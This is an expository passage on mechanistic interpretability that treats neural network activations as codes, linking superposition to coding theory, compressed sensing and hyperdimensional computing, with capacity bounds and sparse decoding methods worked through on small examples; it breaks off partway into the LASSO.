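# Coding theory and hyperdimensional computing as guides to reading neural network internals

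## What it means to treat a layer's activations as a code

Coding theory, a branch of mathematics, studies how to turn a message into a string of symbols so that a receiver can recover it even when some symbols arrive wrong. Hyperdimensional computing, a younger engineering field, represents each symbol as a random vector, typically with more than a thousand entries, and computes by adding and multiplying these vectors. In both fields, many items share a limited number of positions, and a decoder has to separate them.

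Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained neural network's behaviour from its internal numbers, faces a version of the same problem, because networks appear to represent far more properties of their input than they have internal units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an Anthropic-led report by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, gave the question its present form. It showed very small networks representing more properties than they had units and noted how closely this resembles existing mathematics.

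### Neurons, features and the linear model

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each output coordinate of a layer is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. The activations of a layer's d neurons form its activation vector, a point in d-dimensional space. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the data, but it does not assign a meaning to any single neuron.

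In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, a single vector for each word or word fragment runs through the whole network. Every component reads that vector and adds its own output to it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes it as a shared communication channel. No ReLU acts on the stream's individual coordinates, so in theory one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights that read and write it without changing what the network computes. In practice, however, the Anthropic study *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* confirms that individual coordinates stand out. It tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimizer, a training algorithm that rescales its steps separately for each coordinate.

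A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents, such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog". This definition is somewhat loose. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions, leaned towards one (roughly, a property that a large enough network would represent with its own neuron), and warned against settling on a definition too early.

The linear model of activations describes how features combine. Suppose the layer could represent m features. Feature i has a value fᵢ on the current input and a fixed direction wᵢ, which is a vector with d entries. The activation vector is then

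h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ

Working out whether a text is in French may take a lot of nonlinear computation, but only the last step, from feature values to activation vector, is a weighted sum. Word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, gave early evidence for this picture because the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The claim that trained networks generally work this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. It seems to hold for many concepts and fail for some. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites days and months, which lie on circles in two-dimensional subspaces, though researchers dispute how to interpret the circles. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as unresolved whether the hypothesis is the right way to think about network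 computation at all.

### Superposition, interference and coherence

A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer represents m features and m is greater than d, some of their directions must overlap. This arrangement is called superposition. It can work only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input. For example, a page of English tax law would not activate features for French, dogs or chess notation. The relevant case is when the number of active features k is much smaller than the layer's width d, and d is much smaller than m.

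*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with colours. It represents red, green and blue as three arrows of length 1 in a plane, each at 120° to the others, so three features share two dimensions. The arrows sum to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three colours doesn't change the vector. A dark red (one third red and nothing else) therefore lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue. Forbidding colours that use all three components removes the ambiguity, since each point then corresponds to one colour, but it also means white can't be represented.

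The simplest way to read a feature is to take the inner product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. For directions of length 1 this gives

wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), summed over all j other than i

The first term is the value we want. The sum is the interference, the unwanted contribution of other active features. A term in the sum is nonzero only if feature j is active and its direction overlaps with wᵢ. The coherence, μ, is the largest overlap, in absolute value, between any two directions in the set. If at most k features are active and none has an absolute value above 1, the interference on any readout is at most kμ. In the colour example μ is 1/2, which is very high. Wide layers have room for large sets of directions with much lower coherence. The section on capacity covers how large these sets can be.

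Training can produce overlap when features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress 20 artificial features of decreasing importance into 5 numbers and then reconstruct them. With a linear decoder, the network kept the 5 most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse they were. With a ReLU at the output, it did the same when features were always active, but as they became sparser it began to store extra ones, at first in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. Several outside researchers replicated these basic results.

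*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) shows why giving every stored feature its own perpendicular direction is never the best arrangement for rare, independent features. Suppose a layer does this, and we add one more feature pointing opposite to an existing one. If each feature is active with probability p, the gain from representing the new feature is of order p. The loss arises only when both features in the pair are active together, which has a probability of order p², so for small p the gain is larger.

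Real features are not independent, and this changes the effect of interference. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks on data recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. Words that tend to occur together ended up with overlapping directions. For example, "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas", and the twelve months formed a circle. The effect was strongest when the layer was very narrow or when training penalised large weights. This kind of interference helps the network, so decoders that treat all interference as noise are based on a wrong assumption.

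It is still uncertain how far large language models rely on superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey of the field, lists it among the core hypotheses rather than the established facts.

### Why single neurons mislead

If many features share a layer, each neuron's activation is a sum of contributions from many of them. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, and an observer cannot tell which of them is present just from seeing that the neuron is active. The blog post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, under 2% of the total.

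Mixed neurons are not proof of superposition, because a rotation alone can produce them. If two features each have their own neuron and both directions are rotated by 45°, one neuron carries (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and the other (f₁ − f₂)/√2. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and reversing the rotation restores one feature per neuron. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so no rotation can give each feature its own neuron.

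Neurons can also become mixed for other reasons that don't involve superposition. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a network with 16 neurons in its first layer and only 8 logical clauses to handle. Each clause could have had its own neuron, but training still produced overlapping sets of neurons. The blog post's guess is that superposition probably does account for a substantial part of the mixing seen in practice. I would count mixed neurons as weak evidence for superposition, and finding more than d readable features as strong evidence.

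### The correspondence with codes

The vocabulary of coding carries over to a layer almost word for word.

| Role | In an engineered code | In a network layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message | What the sender wants to transmit | The values of the features on this input |
| Codebook | Designed in advance, known to the receiver | The feature directions, a by-product of training |
| Transmitted word | Symbols sent over a channel | The activation vector |
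| Noise | Errors in the channel | Other active features, plus whatever the linear model leaves out |
| Decoder | Built together with the codebook | The network's later layers, and separately the interpreter's tools |

The two standard tools for interpreting activations are the probe and the sparse autoencoder (SAE). A probe is a small model, usually linear, that learns from labelled examples to predict one named property from the activation vector. An SAE is a small network trained without labels. It learns a list of directions, called a dictionary, by rebuilding each activation vector from a few of them.

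Reading a layer's activations differs from ordinary decoding mainly in the codebook. An engineer picks a codebook that makes decoding easy and gives the receiver a copy. An interpreter can record as many transmitted words as they like but has to discover the codebook, which training shaped to improve the network's predictions, with no reward for making it readable to outsiders. The later layers may also not need to recover the message, since they can use a feature without accurately reconstructing its value. So before applying a theorem about random matrices to a trained layer, someone has to check that the layer's directions behave enough like a random matrix.

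Most of the borrowed results come from five bodies of work. One is the study of error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a string of bits. Richard Hamming's 1950 code turns four bits into seven, and its decoder recovers the original four if at most one of the seven has flipped. Superposition can also include redundancy when few features are active, even though it represents m features with only d numbers, where d is smaller than m. Specifying which 10 of 100,000 features are active takes about 144 bits, so even a layer of 1,000 neurons has more capacity than the message needs.

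Compressed sensing is the closest analogue to treating a layer's activations as a code. It stores a long, mostly zero vector as a much smaller number of weighted sums. The vector can be recovered exactly if it is sparse enough and the weights are suitable. The decoder runs a search for each new input. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which extracts features from one of Anthropic's language models, describes superposition as arguably just compressed sensing and the related theory of frames taken seriously for neural networks.

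Random projections multiply a set of long vectors by a random matrix to get short ones. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 guarantees that the distances between the vectors barely change. But reading a layer requires recovering the individual vectors from a sum of several stored ones, and the lemma does not guarantee that this is possible.

A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom proposed in 1970, stores a set in an array of bits by switching on several positions for each member. Its decoder checks whether an item is in the set. It never rejects a member, but it sometimes accepts an item that isn't in the set, and these errors become more common as the array fills up.

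Vector-symbolic architectures (VSAs), also called hyperdimensional computing, store symbols and structures built from them as vectors. Bundling adds vectors into a set, and binding combines two vectors into a pair, such as a colour with a shape. The decoder compares a noisy result with a stored list of all the basic vectors, and finds the right one with high probability if the vectors are long enough. A trained neural network layer doesn't come with such a list. Kleyko, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Nanoscale Hardware*, contrast VSAs with modern neural networks, whose hidden layers an observer often cannot readily parse.

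### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work out by hand the smallest case of superposition, in which a single number stores two features. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise. The two features have opposite directions, so the number is h = f₁ − f₂.

One decoder uses a ReLU. It estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). The other is the best possible linear decoder, which for f₁ works out as p + h/2. With p = 0.05 the four possible inputs look like this:

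| f₁ | f₂ | Probability | h | ReLU estimate of f₁ | Best linear estimate of f₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The usual score here is R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains: 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The ReLU decoder errs only when both features are on, so its mean squared error on each feature is p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p). Dividing one by the other gives

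R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.05 this is about 0.95, and at p = 0.01 about 0.99. The linear decoder scores exactly 0.5 at every p because each feature contributes half of the variance of h, and making both features rarer reduces their contributions equally.

Sharing also gives a lower error than storing f₁ perfectly and always reporting f₂ as off. The total squared error is 2p² for the shared code with its ReLU and p for the alternative, or 0.005 and 0.05 in the example.

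The linear estimate in the table's last column is numerically inaccurate, but it reaches 0.55 only when the first feature is on alone and otherwise never exceeds 0.05. Any threshold between those values correctly detects whether the first feature is on, except on the rare input where both features are on. For the other inputs, the information is present in h, and a single nonlinear step is enough to extract it. When both features are on, h is 0, exactly as when both are off, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

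Whether a layer represents a feature therefore depends on which decoders count, how often the features occur together, and how much error is acceptable. A low score from a linear probe does not show that a feature is absent. Neel Nanda gives an example in a comment published with the report by Elhage and colleagues. Researchers had trained a language model on Othello move sequences, and a probe with one hidden layer could recover the state of the board from the model's activations, but linear probes could not. When Nanda changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "the current player's colour" and "the opponent's colour", a linear probe could recover it too.

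## How many features a layer can store and expose

The number of features that a layer of d neurons can hold depends on what the decoder has to do with them. Even a layer of ordinary width has room for an enormous number of directions. Working out which k of those directions make up a given activation vector is harder, and doing so with one fixed inner product per feature is harder still. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that researchers call capacity, and seemingly contradictory bounds often concern different quantities.

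Most of the theorems give the required layer width in terms of m, the number of features, and k, the number active at once, usually only up to a constant factor. A width "of order k log m" is some fixed multiple of k log m, and the theorem may not specify the multiple.

### Packing nearly perpendicular directions

Suppose no two directions may overlap by more than μ. Choosing directions at random works well. Give each one d entries, and set each entry to +1/√d or −1/√d by tossing a coin. The inner product of two such directions is an average of d independent values of ±1, so its typical size is about 1/√d. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of this kind, limits the probability that it exceeds μ in absolute value to 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is at most m²e^(−dμ²/2). Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many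 Features Can a Language Model Store*, solve this for the width. The coherence stays below μ with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

Since m appears only inside a logarithm, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma leads to the same conclusion. If a projection into d dimensions barely changes the lengths of m perpendicular vectors or the distances between them, the projected vectors stay nearly perpendicular. Noga Alon proved a lower bound in 2003 showing that the lemma is close to the best possible.

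For a given layer width, the exponential growth helps only when μ is large enough. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, with δ = 0.01, the formula guarantees room for about 6 × 10¹⁶ directions at μ = 0.2. At μ = 0.1 it guarantees only about 2,800, fewer than the 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions the layer already has. A million random directions in this layer have a coherence of at most about 0.125.

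Packing limits the overlap between each pair of directions, but an activation vector is a sum of many directions. The three colour arrows from the previous section are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, and they still sum to zero. In larger layers, overlaps can accumulate. With k = 100 active features and a maximum pairwise overlap of μ = 0.125, the bound kμ on the interference is 12.5, while the signal is 1.

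*A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing, 2020) gives a condition that guarantees a set of symbols can be recovered correctly from the sum of their vectors. The decoder takes the inner product of the sum with each symbol's vector and counts the symbol as present if the result is at least half the vector's squared length. Suppose all vectors have length 1, and let μ be the largest absolute inner product between two different symbols' vectors. For a set of k symbols, each member then scores at least 1 − kμ and each non-member at most kμ, so the decoder recovers every set of up to k symbols if μ is below 1/(2k). For a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, this condition guarantees correct decoding only for sets of up to 3 symbols.

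Better-chosen directions would help, but the Welch bound limits how much. The coherence of m unit directions is at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))), which is about 0.0156 here. This argument therefore cannot certify more than 32 active features, however the directions are chosen, though other arguments can certify more.

### The width that sparse decoding needs

If the decoder knows all the feature directions and can search, for each input, for the few that explain the activation vector, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough. This is the central result of compressed sensing, from 2006. In the version Garg and colleagues state, some set of m directions in that many dimensions allows a simple rule to recover every k-sparse list of feature values exactly. Among all the lists that would produce the observed activation vector, the rule picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. The next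 section covers algorithms for this search.

The standard proof relies on the restricted isometry property. Write Wf for the activation vector that a list of feature values f produces, and ‖f‖ for the length of f. The dictionary W has the property at order s, with constant δₛ, if

(1 − δₛ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Wf‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖f‖²

for every f with at most s nonzero entries. In other words, the dictionary roughly preserves the lengths of sparse lists. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, explain why the order that matters is 2k. Two different k-sparse lists f and g differ in at most 2k places. If both gave the same activation vector, W would send their difference to zero, and the left-hand inequality rules that out as long as δ₂ₖ is below 1. A stronger condition, δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1, also keeps recovery stable when bounded noise disturbs the activation vector.

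Random Gaussian directions have the restricted isometry property with high probability once the width is of order k log(m/k). Because this property constrains groups of 2k directions, whereas coherence measures only pairs, it can guarantee recovery when many more features are active.

An informal explanation of the formula is that the required width grows in proportion to the number of bits needed to specify one set of k features out of m, which is of order k log(m/k).

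### One linear readout that works on every input

Searching takes a lot of computation, and neither a linear probe nor a neuron in the next layer does it. The neuron takes one fixed inner product with the activation vector and then applies its nonlinearity.

Garg and colleagues therefore separate two claims that researchers often merge. Linear representation is the linear model of activations from the previous section. Linear accessibility means that each feature i also has a fixed readout vector bᵢ whose inner product with the activation vector is within ε of the feature's value. They ask how wide a layer must be for this to hold for all m features on every k-sparse input with values between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, a width of order k² log m is sufficient, and a width of order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary. The required width is therefore nearly quadratic in k, while the width required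 for sparse decoding is only linear in k.

A short proof shows that k² log m dimensions suffice. Each feature's own direction serves as its readout vector, and the directions are chosen at random with coherence μ below ε/k. At most k features contribute interference, each less than ε/k, so the total stays below ε. Substituting μ = ε/k into the packing formula gives the k² factor.

The lower bound is harder because bᵢ may differ from wᵢ, so it isn't enough to show that some feature directions overlap. Garg and colleagues use the m × m table of inner products between every readout vector and every feature direction. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1. Its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most d because both sets of vectors are d-dimensional. By Alon's theorem, a table with a diagonal near 1 and small entries everywhere else must have a high rank. If d is too small,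 every group of m/(4k + 1) features must therefore contain a pair in which one feature shifts the other's readout by more than ε/k.

The features can be represented as a graph, with one point per feature and a line between two features whenever the readout vector of one picks up more than ε/k from the other. Every group of m/(4k + 1) points contains at least one line, so Turán's theorem gives a minimum number of lines in the whole graph. That minimum is large enough that at least one readout vector picks up more than ε/k from each of 2k other features. At least k of these features shift the readout in the same direction. An input that activates exactly k features from that group moves the readout by more than ε, so the layer fails on that input.

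Adding a bias and an activation function does not change the growth rate. Suppose a neuron computes σ(b·h + c), where σ never decreases, and its output is positive exactly when a feature is on. Then b·h must be larger on every input with the feature than on any input without it, so a threshold on b·h would detect the feature equally well. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for thresholds on features that are either on or off. In the earlier example of two features sharing one number, a threshold on the linear readout likewise detected each feature as well as the ReLU did.

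Comparing feature directions by their angles can mislead, because two nearly parallel directions in a trained network may still be separately readable. Accurate readout requires each readout vector to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but the feature directions can be close to one another. In the same paper, Garg and colleagues build an example from nearly perpendicular vectors cᵢ and two extra vectors a* and b*, setting wᵢ = cᵢ + λa* and bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*. With λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and each feature's direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with its own readout vector. Linear readout still works at a width of order k² log m, although the constant in their bound grows by a factor of (1 + λ)⁴ = 256. The effect disappears if all the vectors have length close to 1 and ε is small.

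### One linear readout that works on a typical input

The k² comes from requiring the readout to work on every input. In the worst case, the k active features all have overlaps of the same sign with some readout vector, so their interference adds up. A network may never receive such an input.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, drops this demand. Fix any set of at most k active features, with values no larger than 1 in size, and then draw all m feature directions at random from the unit sphere. If nothing else disturbs the activation vector, all m readouts wᵢ·h are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

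d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The width is now of order k log m. The proof starts from the overlap between two random directions, which has mean zero and variance 1/d. The interference on one readout is a sum of at most k independent overlaps, so its variance is at most k/d. Positive and negative terms largely cancel, so the typical interference grows like √k, whereas in the worst case it grows like k. The probability that one readout is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−dε²/(2k)). Multiplying by m to cover all the readouts and setting the result equal to δ gives d = (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

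The guarantee covers one active set chosen before the directions are drawn. Covering N such sets at once means replacing δ with δ/N, which adds (2k/ε²) ln N to the width. This increase is manageable even for a billion inputs, since ln N is then only about 21. But the number of possible sets of k features out of m has a logarithm of order k log(m/k), so covering all of them brings the width back up to order k² log(m/k), which accounts for the gap between the typical case and the worst case.

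Vompa tested the theory on random directions, running 40,000 trials for each setting, with k from 2 to 24 and widths from 64 to 512. A Gaussian approximation of the interference predicted the failure rate closely when failures were rare. The paper calls the connection to language models speculative because a trained network may not spread its feature directions uniformly.

### Capacity results from vector-symbolic architectures

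Vompa notes that the k log m scaling matches Thomas and colleagues' theory of hyperdimensional computing. The typical case is natural to study there, because engineers actually draw the vectors at random. Vompa's version also allows active features to have different strengths.

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, calculated how often such a memory makes mistakes. They stored a sequence of k symbols from an alphabet of m by transforming each symbol's vector according to its position and adding the results into one vector of d entries. To name the symbol at a given position, the decoder undoes the transformation for that position and picks the symbol with the largest inner product. For long sequences, the accuracy depends only on m and on the signal-to-noise ratio √(d/k), whatever distribution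 the random vectors come from. When the error probability q is small, the required width is approximately

d = 4k[ln(m − 1) − ln(2q)]

This is again of order k log m.

Frady and colleagues also measured capacity in bits. A vector delivers the most information when it holds so many symbols that the decoder often makes mistakes. It then yields nearly 0.4 bits per neuron with an alphabet of 27 symbols and a little over 0.5 with very large alphabets. An older approximation, accurate only when errors were rare, had put the figure for 27 symbols at about 0.11. Training the encoding and decoding matrices by gradient descent did not improve on random vectors. But the symbols in that experiment were random, so training had no patterns to exploit, whereas a language model's data does have them.

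*Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2026) proves sufficient vector widths for four ways of bundling symbols into a set. In the table, two sets share n members, the smaller set has u other members, and the larger has v.

| Architecture | How it bundles | Task | Sufficient width, up to a constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAP-I | Adds vectors of ±1 | Exact overlap of M pairs of sets, with sizes k₁ and k₂ | k₁k₂ log(M/δ) |
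| MAP-B | Adds vectors of ±1 and keeps only the signs | Deciding which of m symbols are in a set of k | k log(m/δ) |
| Bloom filter | Adds sparse vectors of 0s and 1s, capping entries at 1 | Overlap of two sets, to within ε | (1/ε²) log(1/δ) × (uv + n² + ε(n + v)) |
| Counting Bloom filter | The same without the cap | Overlap of two sets, to within ε | (1/ε²) log(1/δ) × uv |

Checking whether a symbol belongs to a set is the same as finding the set's overlap with a set containing only that symbol. For a set of k symbols and a fixed tolerance, a width of order k log(m/δ) is then enough in all four architectures to test the membership of all m symbols correctly. Comparing two sets of k symbols each generally requires a width of order k².

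MAP-B does surprisingly well for a method that keeps only the signs of the sum. In a bundle of k vectors, each entry agrees with the corresponding entry of a given member with a probability that exceeds 1/2 by only order 1/√k, but this small bias adds up over thousands of entries. Rounding to signs after every addition does much more damage. Clarkson and colleagues show that when ten vectors are added one at a time, with rounding at each step, the first vector agrees with the result on only 50.1% of entries.

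### A budget for a million features

Suppose a layer can represent m = 1,000,000 features, of which k = 100 are active at once. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give a required width of about 920 dimensions for sparse decoding and about 20,000 for linear readout. A typical transformer layer with 4,096 dimensions is therefore wide enough for sparse decoding but much too narrow for linear readout.

Both figures omit the constant factors in their formulas. The 920 is k ln(m/k), and the layer is wide enough for sparse decoding only if the missing constant is below about 4.4. The 20,000 is (k²/ln k) ln(m/k), from the lower bound of Garg and colleagues, but their theorem does not cover these numbers because it assumes that ε is larger than √5 · k^(3/2)/√m. That threshold is about 2.2 here, and an error of 1 is enough to make an active feature look inactive. Their version for on/off features requires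 only that k be below √m, which holds, but its proof reuses the same steps and appears to require m above roughly 4k³, or 4 million. I would therefore treat 20,000 as an illustration of how fast the requirement grows, not as a proven minimum.

Vompa's formula does include its constants. For on/off features ε = 0.5 is a natural tolerance, because a threshold halfway between off and on then separates the two. With δ = 0.01,

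d ≥ (2 × 100/0.25) × ln(200,000,000) ≈ 800 × 19.1 ≈ 15,300

Solving the same formula for k at a width of 4,096 gives 26, so the formula guarantees linear readout in this layer for only about 26 active features.

At first sight, 15,300 and 20,000 suggest that the typical case costs almost as much as the worst case. But the first number includes constants and the second doesn't. A fair comparison looks like this:

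| Task | Formula without constants | With constants, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse decoding, every input | 920 | Constant not given |
| Linear readout, one typical input | 1,400 | 15,300 |
| Linear readout, every input | 20,000 (lower bound) to 138,000 (upper bound) | 830,000 |

The width of 830,000 neurons comes from extending Vompa's formula to every possible set of 100 features, each with value 1. That is not much less than the million neurons needed to give each feature its own. The coherence argument gives an even larger width, about 2.6 million. So with 100 active features, the known constructions allow almost no superposition if a linear readout has to work on every input.

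All the widths in the right-hand column are sufficient conditions, so a narrower layer may still work fairly well. If the 4,096-wide layer has 100 active features, all with value 1, Vompa's Gaussian approximation gives the interference on each readout a standard deviation of √(100/4096), or about 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 finds nearly all the active features but also returns roughly 690 false positives, because it is applied to a million inactive features. Raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves about one false positive but misses about five of the 100 active features. The full formula of Frady and colleagues gives a similar result for a sequence of the same size, with about 93% of symbols correct. So this layer could expose most of 100 equally strong features, even though the guarantee covers only up to 26. Features at half strength would mostly fall below the higher threshold.

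If half of the tolerance must be reserved for noise from sources other than interference, the certified width rises fourfold, to about 61,000.

Nobody knows m or k for a real model. The uncertainty about m matters little, because the required width depends on m only through a logarithm. Going from a million features to a billion would raise the width from 15,300 to only about 20,800. The uncertainty about k matters much more, because the required width is proportional to k. Sparse autoencoders don't resolve it, because in a common design, the TopK SAE, the researcher sets the maximum number of active features in advance.

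The typical-case formula also assumes that features become active independently of how their directions overlap. The small networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on word co-occurrence break this assumption. Overlaps between features that are active together then add up instead of cancelling, so a formula based on random directions can underestimate the interference, although some of that interference may help the readout.

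## Choosing a decoder when the feature directions are known

Suppose an interpreter has the complete dictionary W, a d × m matrix whose column i is the feature direction wᵢ. An activation vector is then h = Wf, where f lists the m feature values, at most k of them nonzero. The task is to recover f from h. Because there are more features than neurons (m > d), infinitely many lists f produce the same h, and decoders differ in how they choose among them. Nobody has a complete dictionary for a language model, but decoding is easier with a known dictionary, so a method that fails here has little chance with an estimated one.

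A small example shows how the main methods differ. Suppose a layer of three neurons represents four features. The first three feature directions are the axes e₁, e₂ and e₃, and the fourth is e₄ = (1, 1, 1)/√3, whose dot product with each axis is about 0.58. Only features 1 and 2 are active, each with value 1, so the activation vector is h = (1, 1, 0).

### Fixed readouts

The matched filter takes the inner product of h with every feature's direction, which means computing Wᵀh. This takes dm multiplications, or about four billion for a layer of 4,096 neurons and a million features. In the example, the four scores are 1, 1, 0 and 1.15. The fourth feature is inactive but gets the highest score because both active features overlap with it.

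A threshold readout turns the scores into a set by counting every feature above some cut-off as active. The coherence condition from the previous section extends to features of unequal strength. If the strongest active feature has value 1 and the weakest has value r, active features score at least r − (k − 1)μ and inactive ones at most kμ, so a cut-off that separates them must exist if

(2k − 1)μ < r

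If the weakest active feature is a tenth as strong as the strongest, the coherence therefore has to be ten times lower than if all active features were equally strong. When the condition fails, the readout may miss weak features or report absent ones. In the example, no cut-off picks out the right features, and neither does keeping the two highest scores.

A pseudoinverse readout is meant to correct for the overlaps. It reads feature i with a vector bᵢ proportional to (WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ, calibrated by scaling it so that bᵢ·wᵢ = 1. Among all readout vectors that give the right value when feature i is active alone, this one has the smallest sum of squared overlaps with the other directions. Once the inverse has been computed, each readout takes the same amount of computation as the matched filter. In the example, the calibrated readout reduces the sum of squared overlaps for feature 1 from 0.33 to 0.2,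 but feature 4 still scores 1.15, compared with 0.8 for features 1 and 2.

The correction matters only if the directions are unevenly spread. Random directions that far outnumber the neurons cover the space almost evenly, which makes WWᵀ nearly a multiple of the identity matrix and the pseudoinverse nearly the same as the matched filter. The directions in a trained layer can be much less evenly spread. A linear probe fitted by regression makes a similar correction using the covariance of real activations, so it also accounts for which features occur together.

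### Greedy search

Matching pursuit, which Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published in 1993, looks for one feature at a time. It finds the direction with the largest absolute inner product with h, takes that inner product as the feature's value, subtracts the feature's contribution, and repeats the search on the residual. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) also refits the values of all the features chosen so far by least squares after each pick. This makes the residual perpendicular to every chosen direction, so OMP never picks the same one twice. Finding k features takes about as much computation as k matched filters plus the refits, or some 400 billion multiplications for 100 features in the layer described above.

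In the example, OMP first picks e₄, which leaves the residual (0.33, 0.33, −0.67). The residual's largest inner product in absolute value is with e₃, so OMP picks e₃ next. The refit gives 1.73e₄ − e₃, which reproduces the activation vector (1, 1, 0) with zero error, although both features are wrong. Plain matching pursuit approaches the same answer more slowly. It alternates between e₄ and e₃, shrinking the residual by a factor of three every two steps, and never selects e₁ or e₂.

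OMP provably finds the right features if (2k − 1)μ < 1. If the values are scaled so that the largest is 1, the direction of that feature scores at least 1 − (k − 1)μ and every inactive feature scores at most kμ, so the top score must belong to an active feature. After the refit, the residual is still a weighted sum of the k active directions, so the same argument applies to the next pick. This is the condition for the threshold readout without the ratio r, so weak features no longer need a lower coherence. The condition still guarantees recovery of at most four active features for the previous section's million random directions. In the example, two active features would require a coherence below 0.33, but the coherence is 0.58.

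Greedy search works best when the active features differ in strength. If feature 2 in the example has value x instead of 1, e₄ scores (1 + x)/√3. This is below e₁'s score when x < 0.73, and OMP then finds both features. If the active features are sorted from strongest to weakest and each is at most α times as strong as the one before it, a geometric series bounds the total interference. The first pick is then correct if μ(1 + α)/(1 − α) < 1, however many features are active. With α = 0.5, a coherence below 1/3 is enough. Later picks need a more careful argument because each refit changes the remaining values.

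### Iterative thresholding and basis pursuit

Iterative hard thresholding (IHT) revises all the feature values together. From a current estimate f it computes

f + ηWᵀ(h − Wf)

where η is a step size, keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. Starting from f = 0, the first iteration is a matched filter that keeps the top k scores. Later iterations apply the matched filter to whatever the current estimate leaves unexplained. Each iteration costs about as much as one matched filter, and the number of iterations doesn't have to match the number of active features. IHT can also drop a feature that it selected by mistake, which OMP cannot do. Thomas Blumensath and Mike Davies proved in 2009 that it recovers every k-sparse list if the dictionary satisfies a sufficiently strong restricted isometry property at order 3k.

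In the example, IHT with η = 0.5 gets stuck on e₄, with value 0.87, and one of the two correct features, with value 0.5. The residual is still half as long as h, so the reconstruction error at least reveals the failure here.

Basis pursuit is the usual name for the compressed-sensing rule from the previous section, which picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values. In the example the lists that reproduce h exactly all have the form

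(1 − t, 1 − t, −t, √3·t)

The correct answer is t = 0, where the absolute values sum to 2. OMP's answer is t = 1, where they sum to 2.73. The sum grows as t moves away from zero in either direction, so basis pursuit returns the correct pair. Knowing that feature values are never negative would also have been enough to find it, because the third entry is negative for any positive t and the fourth is negative for any negative t.

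Finding the list with the fewest nonzero entries is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every dictionary. Basis pursuit is a convex problem, which standard solvers handle reliably. The coherence condition for OMP is also sufficient for basis pursuit, and an interpreter can easily check it. The restricted isometry property gives a stronger guarantee but is less useful in practice. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) points out that certifying that a given matrix has this property is NP-hard, so nobody can check it for a large trained dictionary.

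Real activations contain noise, and insisting on an exact match would fit the noise too. The usual remedy is the LASSO, which minimises

½‖h − Wf‖² + λ(|f₁| + … + |fₘ|)

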